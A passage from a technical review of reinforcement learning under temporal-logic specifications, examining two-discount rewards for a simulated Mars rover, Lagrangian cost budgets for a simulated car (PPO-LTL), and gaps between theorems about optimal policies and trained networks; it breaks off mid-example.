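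If every step is an accepting visit, the return is (1 − r_F)(1 + r_F + r_F² + …) = 1. If there are N ordinary steps between one accepting visit and the next, the return D from an accepting visit satisfies D = (1 − r_F) + r_F γ_F^N D, which gives

D = (1 − r_F) / (1 − r_F γ_F^N) ≈ 1 / (1 + N(1 − γ_F)/(1 − r_F))

With the values from the experiments, the policy that always succeeds now correctly has a higher return (0.92) than the one that succeeds 60 percent of the time (0.6).

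The theorem requires the other discount, r_F, to approach 1 more slowly than γ_F does, so that the ratio (1 − γ_F)/(1 − r_F) goes to zero. Setting r_F = 1 − √(1 − γ_F) achieves this, and the values r_F = 0.99 and γ_F = 0.9999 fit that equation. As γ_F approaches 1, the return of a run with regular accepting visits tends to 1, however long the robot takes between them. A run that makes k accepting visits and then no more earns at most 1 − r_F^k, which tends to 0. The expected return therefore tends to the probability of satisfying the formula. Cai and colleagues conclude that, in this limit, the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. At any fixed γ_F the match is only approximate. With the values above, a policy that always succeeds but needs 100 steps between accepting visits has a return of about 0.5.

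If the rover falls into the crater, the automaton enters its sink and the rover loses all its future rewards, but the reward contains no penalty for the fall itself. Hasanbeig and colleagues also gave a negative reward for reaching the sink, and they say this is why their rover's path bends away from the rim.

### Where the proof needs a finite model

Cai and colleagues state the theorem for robots with continuous states, but their proof uses tools for finite models. It puts the returns in a vector with one entry per product state and multiplies that vector by matrices of transition probabilities. It also divides the states into transient ones, which the robot eventually leaves for good, and recurrent ones, to which it returns infinitely often. A rover that moves a random distance at each step has no chance of returning to exactly the same point, so on a continuous map none of its states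 is recurrent in this sense.

Hasanbeig and colleagues had already pointed out that part of this machinery is specific to finite MDPs, and they argued directly from the automaton's acceptance condition instead. Their proof has a different gap. It assumes what it needs to show, namely that with a suitably tuned discount, a policy more likely to satisfy the formula also has a higher return. They suggest discounting by η at rewarded steps and not discounting elsewhere. With η = 0.9, a policy that collects 50 rewards and then always breaks the formula still earns more than 99 percent of the maximum from rewards, so it would beat a policy that satisfies the formula nine times out of ten.

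Finiteness also matters for a second reason. The theorem describes a limit, but a program must train with some fixed γ_F below 1. A finite product has finitely many deterministic policies, so some γ_F is high enough to rank the best of them correctly. A continuous map allows infinitely many policies. Suppose the rover can choose ever longer detours around the crater, and a detour that puts N steps between targets succeeds with probability 1 − 1/N. At any fixed γ_F, a detour of some finite length earns the highest return, although a longer one would be safer.

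Two details of the 2021 paper need correction even for finite models. The first is an intermediate theorem stating that the expected return tends to the probability of eventually reaching one of the accepting sets. A rover that visits every target once and then drives into the crater is a counterexample, since it reaches all the sets but its return tends to 0. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) give the correct statement in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, where the expected return tends to the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often.

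The second problem is the rule for refilling the list T. The program refills an empty list only at the next accepting visit, leaves out the set the robot is then visiting, and gives no reward for that visit. If the formula has a single accepting set, as in "visit T1, T2 and T3 in order", the refilled list is always empty and the robot is never rewarded again. Putting every set back on the list as soon as it empties solves this. With both repairs, the theorem holds for finite models.

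### The bonus for intermediate steps

In the task "visit T1, T2 and T3 in order", only the visit to T3 leads to an accepting state. The robot would have to complete the whole task by chance before it earned anything. Cai and colleagues therefore add a shaping term, which changes the reward for moving from state x to state x′ to

R′ = R(x) + γ(x)Φ(x′) − Φ(x)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a term of this form leaves the best policies unchanged for any function Φ, which they called a potential. The robot loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it, so the potentials cancel over a whole run. The proof requires Φ to depend only on the state.

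In the rover's reward, Φ equals η_Φ(1 − r_F) if the robot has not yet visited the automaton state q in the current round, and 0 if it has, where η_Φ is a positive constant the designer chooses. Computing Φ requires a second list, T_Φ, of automaton states not yet visited. This list is not part of the state (s, q, T), so the same state can have different potentials at different times, and the 1999 theorem doesn't apply.

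The paper's example, where η_Φ is 1, shows this effect. When the automaton moves from q₀ to q₁, the robot earns γ_F(1 − r_F), or almost 0.01. The program then removes q₁ from the list, which lowers the potential of q₁ to 0, so the robot loses no reward when the automaton leaves q₁. The move from q₁ to q₂ therefore earns almost 0.01 again, whereas with a true potential it would have earned slightly less than zero.

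The shaping term is therefore a bonus for each new automaton state, and it can change which policy is best. Suppose a formula allows two ways to complete a round, and one passes through two extra automaton states. The short round earns 0.02, half from the accepting reward and half from the bonus for reaching the accepting state. The long round earns 0.04. A policy that takes the long way and succeeds 60 percent of the time can have a higher return than one that takes the short way and always succeeds. In the paper's six tasks, every complete round passes through the same automaton states, so the bonus probably did no harm there.

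### One pair of networks for each automaton state

The training algorithm is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method from 2015 for continuous actions. The robot takes the action its actor outputs, plus some random noise for exploration, and stores each step in memory. The critic learns to predict the reward of a step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The program then adjusts the actor towards actions with higher predicted values.

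Both rover papers use a modular version of this algorithm, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each automaton state has its own actor, critic and memory, so the 2020 rover needed 13 pairs of networks for the Victoria crater. While the automaton is in q₁, the first pair controls the robot and learns from the steps taken in q₁. When the robot reaches its next target, the automaton moves to q₂ and another pair takes over. The critic for q₁ learns the value of that last step from the critic for q₂, so the value of finishing the mission spreads back to its early stages.

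Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover these networks. A network only approximates the values, and training has to stop after finitely many steps, so the resulting policy "might be sub-optimal". Like Hasanbeig and colleagues before them, they leave the size of the shortfall outside the scope of the paper. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic Specifications using Deep Neural Networks*, are more careful in their claims. They state their theorem only for finite MDPs, promise only that the best policy satisfies the formula with a probability above zero, and note that DDPG is not guaranteed to converge (the learned values can diverge).

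### Six tasks, 200 runs each

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a ball in a 600-metre square, a pole balanced on a cart, and two Mars maps. On the map of Melas Chasma, a canyon region of about 456 by 322 kilometres, the rover had to keep visiting two clusters of spots that may have water. They compared the method with a single DDPG network that used the same reward and the same list T.

| Task | Separate networks: success | Single network: success | Training time (separate / single) |
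|---|---|---|---|
| Ball: keep visiting two regions | 100% | 0% | 12.1 / 11.3 minutes |
| Ball: visit Region 1, then Region 2 | 100% | 77.5% | 20.4 / 17.0 minutes |
| Cart-pole: keep moving between two zones | 100% | 23.5% | 13.6 / 14.1 minutes |
| Cart-pole: visit green, then yellow | 100% | 61% | 21.0 / 20.2 minutes |
| Melas Chasma: keep visiting two clusters | 100% | 0% | 5.4 / 5.5 hours |
| Victoria crater: keep visiting twelve points | 100% | 0% | 50.0 / 48.0 hours |

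The separate networks took about as long to train as the single one, because the program updates only one pair at each step. For the endless tasks, a finite run can't show that the rover would continue forever. The rover paths plotted in the paper cover one complete round.

Some of the single network's failures come from how it was trained. Every training episode in this comparison started in the automaton's first state, so a robot that rarely reached the second target hardly ever practised reaching the third. Wang, Li and colleagues measured the effect of the starting state using one network that steered a simulated car through four regions in order. When every episode started at the first stage, the car succeeded from 13.3 percent of 30 starting points. When episodes started at random stages, it succeeded from 63.3 percent, after the same total number of training steps.

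The evidence for the list T is weaker. For the ball and the cart-pole, Cai and colleagues ran the version without the list ten times and picked the worst result for the comparison. This shows that the version without the list can fail, but not how often it does.

Two hundred successes in 200 runs are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1.5 percent. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent at p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015. A rover that failed 1.5 percent of the time would have a 78 percent chance of at least one failure in 100 missions. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

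The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that their starting points resemble those the robot will meet in use. It also applies to only one trained network at a time, so the 1,200 successful runs in the table can't be pooled, because they come from six policies. Training again with a new random seed would produce a seventh policy.

In a more thorough test from the 2020 experiments, Hasanbeig and colleagues ran a rover from all 18,202 safe landing positions in Melas Chasma. The rover had to visit the safer of the two clusters and then the riskier one. It succeeded from 98.8 percent of the positions and failed from about 220. At the Victoria crater, their rover succeeded in all 200 runs, but every run began at the first target. A policy that fails from 1.2 percent of positions would pass all 200 trials from random positions about 9 percent of the time.

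### When the formula is wrong

Cai and colleagues misplace the negation in their safety clause, writing ¬□U (not always unsafe) instead of □¬U (never unsafe). The error recurs in both Mars tasks, both cart-pole tasks and the example about T1, T2 and T3. They almost certainly built the automaton from the correct formula, because the paper mentions its sink. A single safe step would permanently satisfy the clause as written, so it would need no sink.

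The theorem would still have held if someone had entered the printed formula into the translation software. The best policy would have had the highest possible probability of visiting all the targets without staying in the crater the entire time. The success rates could also have been 100 percent, because the same automaton would have been used to evaluate the runs. Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote the clause correctly a year earlier.

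Other formulas in this literature have errors that are harder to spot. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin describe a task in which a walking robot speeds up and then comes to a full stop. They write it as ◇(v > v₁ ∧ ◇(v < 0)), where v is the forward speed and v₁ is the target speed. A full stop means v = 0, which does not satisfy v < 0, but a robot could satisfy the formula by running, rocking backwards for an instant and running on.

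In a task from Wang, Li and colleagues, a car must reach region a or region b first. If it reaches b first, it must then go to d without entering c. Their formula is ◇(a ∧ ◇d) ∨ ◇(b ∧ (¬c U d)). A car that visits b, crosses c, and then goes to a and d breaks the rule as they describe it but satisfies the formula, because ◇(a ∧ ◇d) holds.

A designer can catch mistakes like these before training by writing a few short label sequences for which the right answer is obvious, such as "ground, crater, T1, T2, T3", and checking that the automaton accepts or rejects each one as it should. A proof about the reward can't reveal these mistakes because it takes the formula as given.

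### Finding the reward among obstacles

The rover crosses mostly open ground, so random noise in its actions is enough to bring it to the first target. This no longer works in a space full of obstacles. In *Overcoming Exploration*, Cai, Aasi and colleagues (2023) tested earlier automaton-based rewards, including the modular method, on a simulated car and quadrotor in cluttered surroundings, and the success rate was 0 percent on every task.

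The remedy is to plan a path first. RRT\*, a standard path planner, grows a tree of straight, collision-free segments through a map of the surroundings and finds a short route to the goal. The program places a ball around each point of the route. The robot earns a reward whenever it reaches a ball closer to the goal than any it has reached before, a much larger reward at the goal, and a penalty for touching an obstacle. The planner doesn't account for how the robot moves, so the route may contain turns the robot can't make. This matters little because the robot can skip balls and still earn the later rewards.

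The condition "closer than any before" depends on the past, as the 2021 bonus did. This time the program adds the number of the furthest ball to the state, so the reward depends only on information available to the policy.

Their theorem guarantees less than the 2021 theorem. If the reward at the goal is large enough, the best policy has a probability above zero of reaching the goal without touching an obstacle. Yuan and colleagues used the same weak criterion. A second theorem extends the result to neural networks "in the limit", but the only argument given is an appeal to "the nature of nonlinear regressions in deep neural networks".

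The measured results are much better than the theorem guarantees. The method splits a mission into legs and trains a separate policy for each, and every policy succeeded in all 200 trials of its leg. Each leg was tested separately, so the trials did not cover the transitions between legs, where the rover might reach one target facing a wall and have to start the next leg from there. The rover also still learns about obstacles by hitting them, a problem that Cai and others later addressed with barrier functions.

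In *Mission-driven Exploration for Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Task Specifications*, Wang, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) guide the robot's exploration without changing its reward. They replace some of its random actions with actions likely to bring the automaton one step closer to acceptance. The program picks a region that would trigger such a step, and a small network, trained beforehand in a simulator, chooses among 23 combinations of speed and turning rate to head for it.

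They prove nothing about satisfaction and declare the link between reward and probability out of scope. Their reward even gives the robot 10 points for entering states that an accepted run may visit only finitely often. But their test is stricter than most, because it includes maps that the robot has never seen. A run counts as a success if it reaches accepting states at least twice in 500 steps without breaking the formula. On the easiest task, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without guided exploration, did best. The three harder tasks, each run from 120 starting points, gave these results:

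| Task | Training maps | New maps |
|---|---|---|
| Three regions, 10 to 12 obstacles | 72.5% | 63% |
| Four regions, one order constraint | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Two regions in order, two others forever | 88.3% | 42.5% |

The standard algorithms scored close to zero on these tasks, except for one that scored 22.5 percent on the second. The drop from 88.3 to 42.5 percent suggests that the rover, which earned all its perfect scores on maps it had trained on, would do worse in a new crater.

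### Gradients through the simulator

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin keep the two-discount reward and look for a faster way to learn from it. Their example is a car moving at 10 metres per second that must stop in a parking area without driving onto the grass behind it. Constant braking works between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared and fails outside that range. The return is almost flat on both sides of the range and jumps at its edges, so a learner that brakes too gently gets almost no indication that it should brake harder.

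A differentiable simulator can compute how a small change in an action would change everything that follows. This is no help if the reward depends on yes-or-no labels, so Bozkurt, Belta and Lin replace the labels with probabilities. A statement g(s) > 0 is treated as true with probability 1/(1 + e^{−g(s)}), which is one half at the boundary and close to 1 well inside the region. The automaton then has a probability of being in each state. The reward is (1 − r_F) times the total probability of the accepting states, and the whole calculation is differentiable.

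The researchers tested the method on a cart-pole and three simulated walking robots, with five random seeds each. The gradient-based algorithms came close to the best possible return within about 20 million steps on the cart-pole and the one-legged robot. On the cart-pole, SAC learned nothing useful in 100 million steps. The gradient-based algorithms lost their advantage when they were given the ordinary reward with hard labels, so the advantage comes from the soft labels.

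The scores are returns computed with the soft labels, which the paper treats as stand-ins for the probability of satisfying the formula. A return of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the robot satisfied the formula in 80 percent of its runs. A theorem in the paper is supposed to limit the difference between soft and hard returns, but its proof considers only the case in which the soft labels get every atomic statement wrong at once, and a single wrong statement can be enough to make the returns differ. For example, if a and b are both false forever, each by a margin of 5, the hard return for the formula □◇(a ∨ b) is 0. With discounts of 0.99 and 0.9999, the soft return is 0.57, although the theorem's limit on the difference is less than 0.005. The difference is large because the robot collects a little undeserved reward at every step, even though each soft label is wrong with a probability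 of only 0.7 percent.

### Deadlines

The rover has no time limit between targets. *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses metric interval temporal logic to add time windows to the automaton. This logic attaches intervals to the operators of LTL, as STL does, but keeps true-or-false statements and, in this paper, counts time in whole steps. A transition is available only within its window. If the robot arrives too early or too late, the automaton moves to a sink. The robot earns a reward only if it meets all its time limits.

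The definitions cover finite models, including ones in which the robot only partly observes its surroundings. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the robot consistently learned to meet its deadlines in all three experimental settings: a 5-by-5 grid, a 10-by-10 grid and a simulated office. The finite-state arguments behind the two-discount theorem can be used on grids like these, provided the state includes the elapsed time. A continuous map with continuous time would raise the same difficulties as the rover's proof.

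Time windows also allow new errors in the formula. The paper's main example has the form □◇_[0,10] a ∧ □◇_[0,10] b, if both windows run from 0 to 10. This requires that, at every moment, the robot visit both a and b within the next 10 steps. The paper's three-state automaton checks for a visit to a, then a visit to b, and so on, each within its window. If the clock restarts each time the automaton changes state, a robot that takes 9 steps from a to b and 9 steps back satisfies the automaton but violates the formula, because it visits a only every 18 steps.

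## A simulated car penalised for breaking traffic rules

The rover in the previous section earned its reward from the formula alone, but a car in traffic has to reach a destination while following the rules. PPO-LTL, a training method from March 2026, treats the two separately. The car earns reward for driving along its route, while automata detect violations of rules written in LTL, and each violation adds a cost. The policy is trained to maximise reward while keeping costs within a set limit. The experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator, and ZonesEnv, where a simulated robot moves between coloured zones and has to avoid the walls.

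### A budget for costs

This kind of problem is a constrained MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with a cost function c and a budget d. The task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

Here J_R is the expected return and J_C is the expected discounted cost. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) say this version is popular because the cost has the same form as the return. A critic that can learn to predict one can learn to predict the other. They also cover stricter constraints, such as a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and note that these are much harder to solve directly.

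With a single reward, the designer has to decide in advance how heavily to penalise a collision relative to each metre of progress. In a constrained MDP, the designer sets the constraint limit d instead, and training finds the penalty's weight.

### From a broken rule to a cost

PPO-LTL monitors seven kinds of violation: collisions, leaving the track, crossing lane markings, wrong heading, weaving, speeding and jerky steering. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata read the labels at every step, and a "logic-to-cost" mechanism converts violations into numerical costs. The rule □¬collision ("never collide") needs only two automaton states, one for no collision so far and a sink, which the automaton cannot leave once a collision has occurred. The car incurs the cost when the automaton moves to the sink.

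The automaton's memory matters more for a rule such as "after a red light, don't cross the line until it turns green", where crossing the line is only sometimes a violation.

The designer of such a monitor must also decide what happens after the first violation, because a run never leaves the sink. The program can penalise the car once, penalise it at every later step, or reset the automaton so that a second collision brings the same penalty as the first. The same limit on the total penalty restricts the car differently in each case.

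A parked car, like the parked rover, breaks no safety rule, so it receives no penalty. TIRL-PPO, one of the baselines in CARLA, lasted 9,460 steps at almost zero speed.

### How training sets the price of a violation

Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one by subtracting the excess cost from the return:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d )

The number λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "a learned price of constraint violation".

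PPO-LTL combines this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm from 2017. PPO estimates the advantage of each action the car tried, meaning how much more reward it led to than the policy's average from the same state. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can shift the policy. In the Lagrangian version, the reward advantage A_R becomes A_R − λA_C, where A_C is the advantage computed from costs. Each round of training has three steps:

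1. The car drives with the current policy, and the program records rewards and costs.
2. PPO updates the policy using the combined advantage.
3. The program compares the average cost Ĵ_C with the budget and changes the price to λ + β(Ĵ_C − d), keeping it between 0 and a cap Λ. The constant β is the multiplier's learning rate.

Suppose the cost limit is 0.02, β is 0.01 and the average cost is 0.25. The penalty weight then rises by 0.0023 each round. If cutting across a lane marking earns 0.1 in extra reward and incurs a cost of 1, the extra reward exceeds the penalty until the weight reaches 0.1, which takes 44 rounds from zero. Once the car stops cutting across and the average cost drops to zero, the weight falls by 0.0002 per round. When it drops below 0.1, the extra reward exceeds the penalty again.

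This cycle is a well-known weakness. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update to the penalty weight is integral control, in control engineering terms. Because the weight depends on the accumulated excess over the constraint's limit, it reacts late and overshoots, and the robot breaks the constraint during training. They add terms to the update for the current excess and for how fast it is changing.

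Researchers were still trying to reduce the oscillation in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, which reduced the oscillation in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns methods in which a network sets a separate penalty weight for each state. Such a network can make the oscillation worse, partly because it may penalise safe states too heavily when they lie close to dangerous ones.

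### What a budget of 0.02 permits

The stricter of the two main versions of PPO-LTL in CARLA has a cost limit of 0.02. How many violations this allows depends on how the costs are added up. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts as 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. The limit then allows one such collision in about 41 percent of episodes (0.02/0.049).

PPO-LTL's theory uses a normalised cost, which is the discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ. Even a collision at the very first step then counts only 0.01, so the car could have one in every episode. The developers' measurements use another quantity, the average cost per episode. If that is a plain sum, the same budget is far stricter:

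| How costs add up | Weight of a collision at step 300 | Episodes that may contain one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 2% |
| Discounted sum | 0.049 | 41% |
| Normalised discounted sum | 0.00049 | 100% |

A budget d on the discounted sum gives some protection early in a run. With discount factor γ, a collision within the first H steps adds at least γ^H to the sum, so its probability is at most d/γ^H. This upper bound is 5.5 percent for the first 100 steps, but it exceeds 100 percent by step 390. Episodes for the stricter version of PPO-LTL lasted 703 steps on average. Keeping the probability of a collision below 1 percent over that many steps would require a budget of about 0.0000085.

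*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) makes the same point about averages in general. Keeping the average probability of being safe above a threshold is necessary but not sufficient for a safe trajectory. However, a constraint with enough extra margin can ensure safety up to a chosen time.

An average also hides how costs vary between runs. On the Car Goal benchmark, *Saute RL* (2022) reports an average cost of 16.7 for a Lagrangian method, but the worst 1 percent of runs had costs of 64 or more. Stooke and colleagues' method lowered the average to 13.7, but its worst 1 percent had costs of at least 83. Sauté RL adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. Its average cost was 0.22, and its 99th percentile was zero.

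### Convergence to a neighbourhood

The theorem about PPO-LTL concerns the gradient of L, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters would raise L fastest. At a stationary point the gradient is zero. Let g_t be this gradient in round t, adjusted for limits on the parameters. The proof shows that over T rounds

(1/T) Σ E‖g_t‖² ≤ K/(αT) + 2C₁(σ² + a²) + 2C₂α + 2ΛG_C √( 2(G² + σ² + a²) )

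Here α is the policy's learning rate, σ² measures the noise in the gradient estimates, and a is their bias, including the bias from PPO's clipping. G and G_C are upper limits on the size of the gradients of L and the cost, respectively. K, C₁ and C₂ are constants.

Only the first term vanishes as training continues, so the policy converges to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, and the other terms determine its size. The last term stays at about 2.8ΛG_C G even with perfect estimates and a tiny learning rate. Since ‖g_t‖² never exceeds G², the bound is informative only if ΛG_C is less than about 0.35G.

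A tighter bound would still not limit the rate of violations, because a policy that always crashes can be a stationary point, where no small change to the policy improves L. For example, if the car hits the wall at full speed and steering slightly more or less makes no difference, the gradient is zero.

A second bound, on the multiplier's updates, is more relevant to the budget because the multiplier changes in proportion to the excess cost. But this bound contains the term G²/(2β), which is 50G² at β = 0.01, so it can't show that the policy meets its budget. Even if the policy did, the budget would permit the collisions calculated above.

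In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use a constraint that can directly limit the probability of a collision during an episode. Each update follows the reward gradient as closely as it can while meeting a condition designed to keep the policy within the limit. They prove that if the initial policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than an amount set by the bias of the estimates and the sampling error.

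The formula requires about 258,000 runs per update to keep one of the error terms at 0.01 over 1,000 updates with 99 percent confidence, and a second condition requires more runs for networks with more parameters. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, on a humanoid robot and a small drone, don't meet all the assumptions.

### Results over three seeds

Plain PPO had a collision rate of 0.262 ± 0.115 in CARLA, and the stricter version of PPO-LTL reduced it to 0.143 ± 0.110. The developers describe this as a 45 percent reduction. Other configurations gave these results:

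| Configuration | Collision rate | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian PPO without automata | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 23.6% |
| PPO-LTL without the collision rule | 0.159 ± 0.027 | 0.9% |
| Collision cost only, loosest setting | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 26.9% |

The difference between plain PPO and the stricter version is 0.119. If the ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference is −0.14 to 0.37, so the method may have prevented most of the collisions or caused more. About 15 seeds per method would probably be enough to detect a difference of this size.

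The stricter version also has the lowest collision rate of 22 variants in the developers' tables, including some with deliberately loosened settings and some that use only a collision cost. The variants average 0.244, close to plain PPO. With this much variation between seeds, the best of 22 equally good variants would be expected to score about 0.12 by luck alone.

Removing the collision rule barely changed the collision rate, so the results don't show that this rule caused the improvement. The developers conclude from the ablations that the car needs several rules together to drive in a balanced way. The results give this some support, because the car without the collision rule completed less than 1 percent of its route, and a car that hardly moves has few chances to hit anything. But the stricter version's route completion varied widely, averaging 7.7 percent with a standard deviation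 of 10.7 points.

The final penalty weights also make it less clear what reduced the collisions. The stricter version ended with an average cost of 0.25, over 12 times its limit if both use the same units, but a penalty weight of only 0.03. The version with a limit of 0.1 met its limit, and its weight had fallen to 0.00, so by then it was training almost like plain PPO. A version with a limit of 0.05 reached a weight of 0.71, yet its collision rate was 0.273.

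The meaning of the collision rate is unclear. The developers define violation rates as the number of violations divided by the number of steps. But one baseline has 164.3 collisions, an episode length of 93 steps and a collision rate of 0.267. These figures can't all be right under that definition unless they cover different periods.

In ZonesEnv, plain PPO hit the wall at a rate of 3.7 percent, and the two main versions of PPO-LTL at 4.3 and 4.7 percent. The developers say this is because plain PPO avoids walls well but can't enforce complex rules about the order of events. They make a similar point about Lagrangian PPO without automata, which earned a reward of 23.23 against about 18 for PPO-LTL but had a violation cost of 56.98. That result supports using automata for temporal rules. The wall-hit rates have standard deviations of more than 3 percentage points, so they give no evidence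 of a difference in either direction.

A baseline named PPO-Shielding hit the wall at a rate of 12 percent. A true shield, computed from a correct model of the robot, would have prevented these collisions by blocking the actions that lead to them.

### Signal temporal logic as the constraint

*Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2022) applied the same idea to STL four years earlier. Its simulated two-wheeled robot had to save fuel while visiting each of two regions at least once in every 100 steps. As in the τ-MDP, the state contained the recent past, here 100 positions and headings, or 300 numbers. Ikemoto and Ushio compressed these to five: the robot's current position and heading, and for each region a number that recorded how recently the robot was there. Without the compression, the robot did not learn the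 task.

The constraint requires a second return, discounted by 0.99 per step, to be at least −40. The robot receives almost exactly 0 at each step if the last 100 steps include both regions, and −1 otherwise, so a robot that always fails collects about −100. The threshold has to allow some violations because the robot starts outside both regions. But a robot that takes 40 steps to visit both, obeys the rule until step 270 and breaks it at every step from then to 1,000 collects −39.7. It meets the threshold despite violating the formula for most of the run.

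Ikemoto and Ushio treated the threshold as a setting to tune and measured success separately on 100 trajectories. Over ten seeds, the success rate rose with the second return. They also split the 600,000 training steps into two phases. The robot learned only to satisfy the formula for the first 300,000 steps, then learned to save fuel as well. In a second task, where the robot had to reach a region and stay there, the second return stayed far below its threshold without the first phase.

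*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) infers temporal-logic rules from demonstrations and then trains a robot to obey them with a cost budget, d, of zero. The cost is 1 if a trajectory violates the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so meeting the budget means that the robot violates the rule with probability zero. Some violations can only be detected at the end of an episode, so the method spreads their cost over the steps that led there. But with d = 0, the standard update can never lower the Lagrange multiplier, the weight given to the cost, because the average cost is never negative. There is also no proof that training brings the network's expected cost to zero. In the experiments, a learned rule transferred to a physical task in which the robot inserted a peg into a shallow hole while keeping it in contact with the edge.

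### A fixed price

Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, object that constrained MDPs limit expected violations, whereas the designer wants the formula satisfied. They want the policy with the highest reward among those most likely to satisfy the formula. They keep the multiplier λ fixed during training and maximise the ordinary return plus λV, where V is a return based on visits to accepting states.

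Their theorem gives a sufficient price. Suppose every policy that fails to reach the highest possible V falls short of it by more than some gap ε. If

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a single step, then the policy that maximises the sum also maximises V. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.99 and a gap of 0.01, λ has to exceed 10,000.

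The gap may not exist. For example, a policy could take the right action at the start with probability 1 − p and a fatal one with probability p. As p shrinks, the policy's V gets arbitrarily close to the maximum without reaching it. Shah and colleagues say the conditions for the gap are often unknown, and they choose λ by experiment. In a simple two-dimensional world, the robot had to keep visiting three regions while avoiding a fourth, and it earned bonuses elsewhere. With λ at 100 or 200, it collected bonuses worth 63 to 70 and averaged no visits to an accepting state. With λ at 300, it averaged two such visits and collected bonuses worth 37.

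A large reward for reaching an accepting state doesn't help if the robot never finds one by chance. Cycle experience replay also rewards partial progress. It lists the cycles in the automaton that lead from one accepting visit to the next. After an episode, it finds the cycle along which the robot got furthest and gives an equal share of the reward for each transition the robot completed. On an extended horizon, the robot averaged between 1.8 and 2.6 accepting visits in three environments. With an unshaped reward, the robot averaged none, but in the two-dimensional world it collected bonuses worth 103, compared with 45 under cycle experience replay.

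### Logic in the training loss

All these methods build the rule into the rewards or penalties the robot receives as it acts. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) instead puts it into the loss function of a network that learns from recorded trajectories and never acts during training. The network is a transformer, which predicts the next item in a sequence, as a language model does. A Trajectory Transformer predicts states, actions and rewards, while a Decision Transformer predicts actions that fit a requested return.

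The rules are formulas of LTL over finite traces, so an ordinary automaton can check them at the end of each sequence. The training loss is

L = αL_φ + (1 − α)L_D, with L_φ = −log P̂

where L_D measures how badly the network predicts the recorded data, and P̂ is the estimated probability that a sequence generated by the network satisfies the formula. To estimate it, the program samples sequences and runs them through the automaton. As with the soft labels in the previous section, both the samples and the automaton's states are probabilities, which makes P̂ differentiable. The weight α plays a similar role to the multiplier, but it stays fixed.

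P̂ refers to sequences that the network generates. If the network predicts that a step to the left leads to a free cell when that cell contains a bomb, the sequence still counts as safe. Only L_D ties the predictions to the data, and at α = 0.8 it has a fifth of the weight.

Ansarifard and colleagues tested the method on a grid with bombs, walls and goal cells, using three training runs per setting. Without the logic loss, the Decision Transformer always hit a bomb. Values of α up to 0.4 made no difference. At 0.6 it avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it avoided every bomb and always reached a goal. The grid has a single start cell and the network always picks the most probable action, so the test episodes may be nearly identical and the perfect score may reflect a single good path.

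The Trajectory Transformer improved much less. Its rate of satisfying "never enter a bomb cell" rose from 35.3 to 49.9 percent. When the formula also required reaching a goal, the rate rose from 1.8 to 4.7 percent, and the robot still hit a bomb in 65 percent of episodes. Ansarifard and colleagues have no explanation yet for the difference between the two networks.

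## Why proofs about the best policy do not cover the trained network

The two-discount theorem for the Mars rover concerns the policy with the highest possible return, and the theorem for penalised cars guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of a stationary point. Neither covers the trained network. Even if the best policy satisfies the formula, we can conclude that the network does too only if four more conditions hold. At the discount used in training, the policy with the highest return must also be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Training must converge to that policy. Any error left in the network must be too small to matter. The robot must meet the same states, probabilities and labels in use as it did in training.

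A discount factor close to 1 brings the return closer to the probability of success but also makes learning less stable and errors more harmful.

### A discount that favours the riskier policy

Suppose a robot only has to reach A, after which its automaton stays in an accepting state forever. Under the two-discount reward, arriving at A is worth 1, and each step before that multiplies the value by γ_F. One policy takes a detour that always reaches A after 8,000 steps. Another takes a 200-step shortcut that reaches A half the time.

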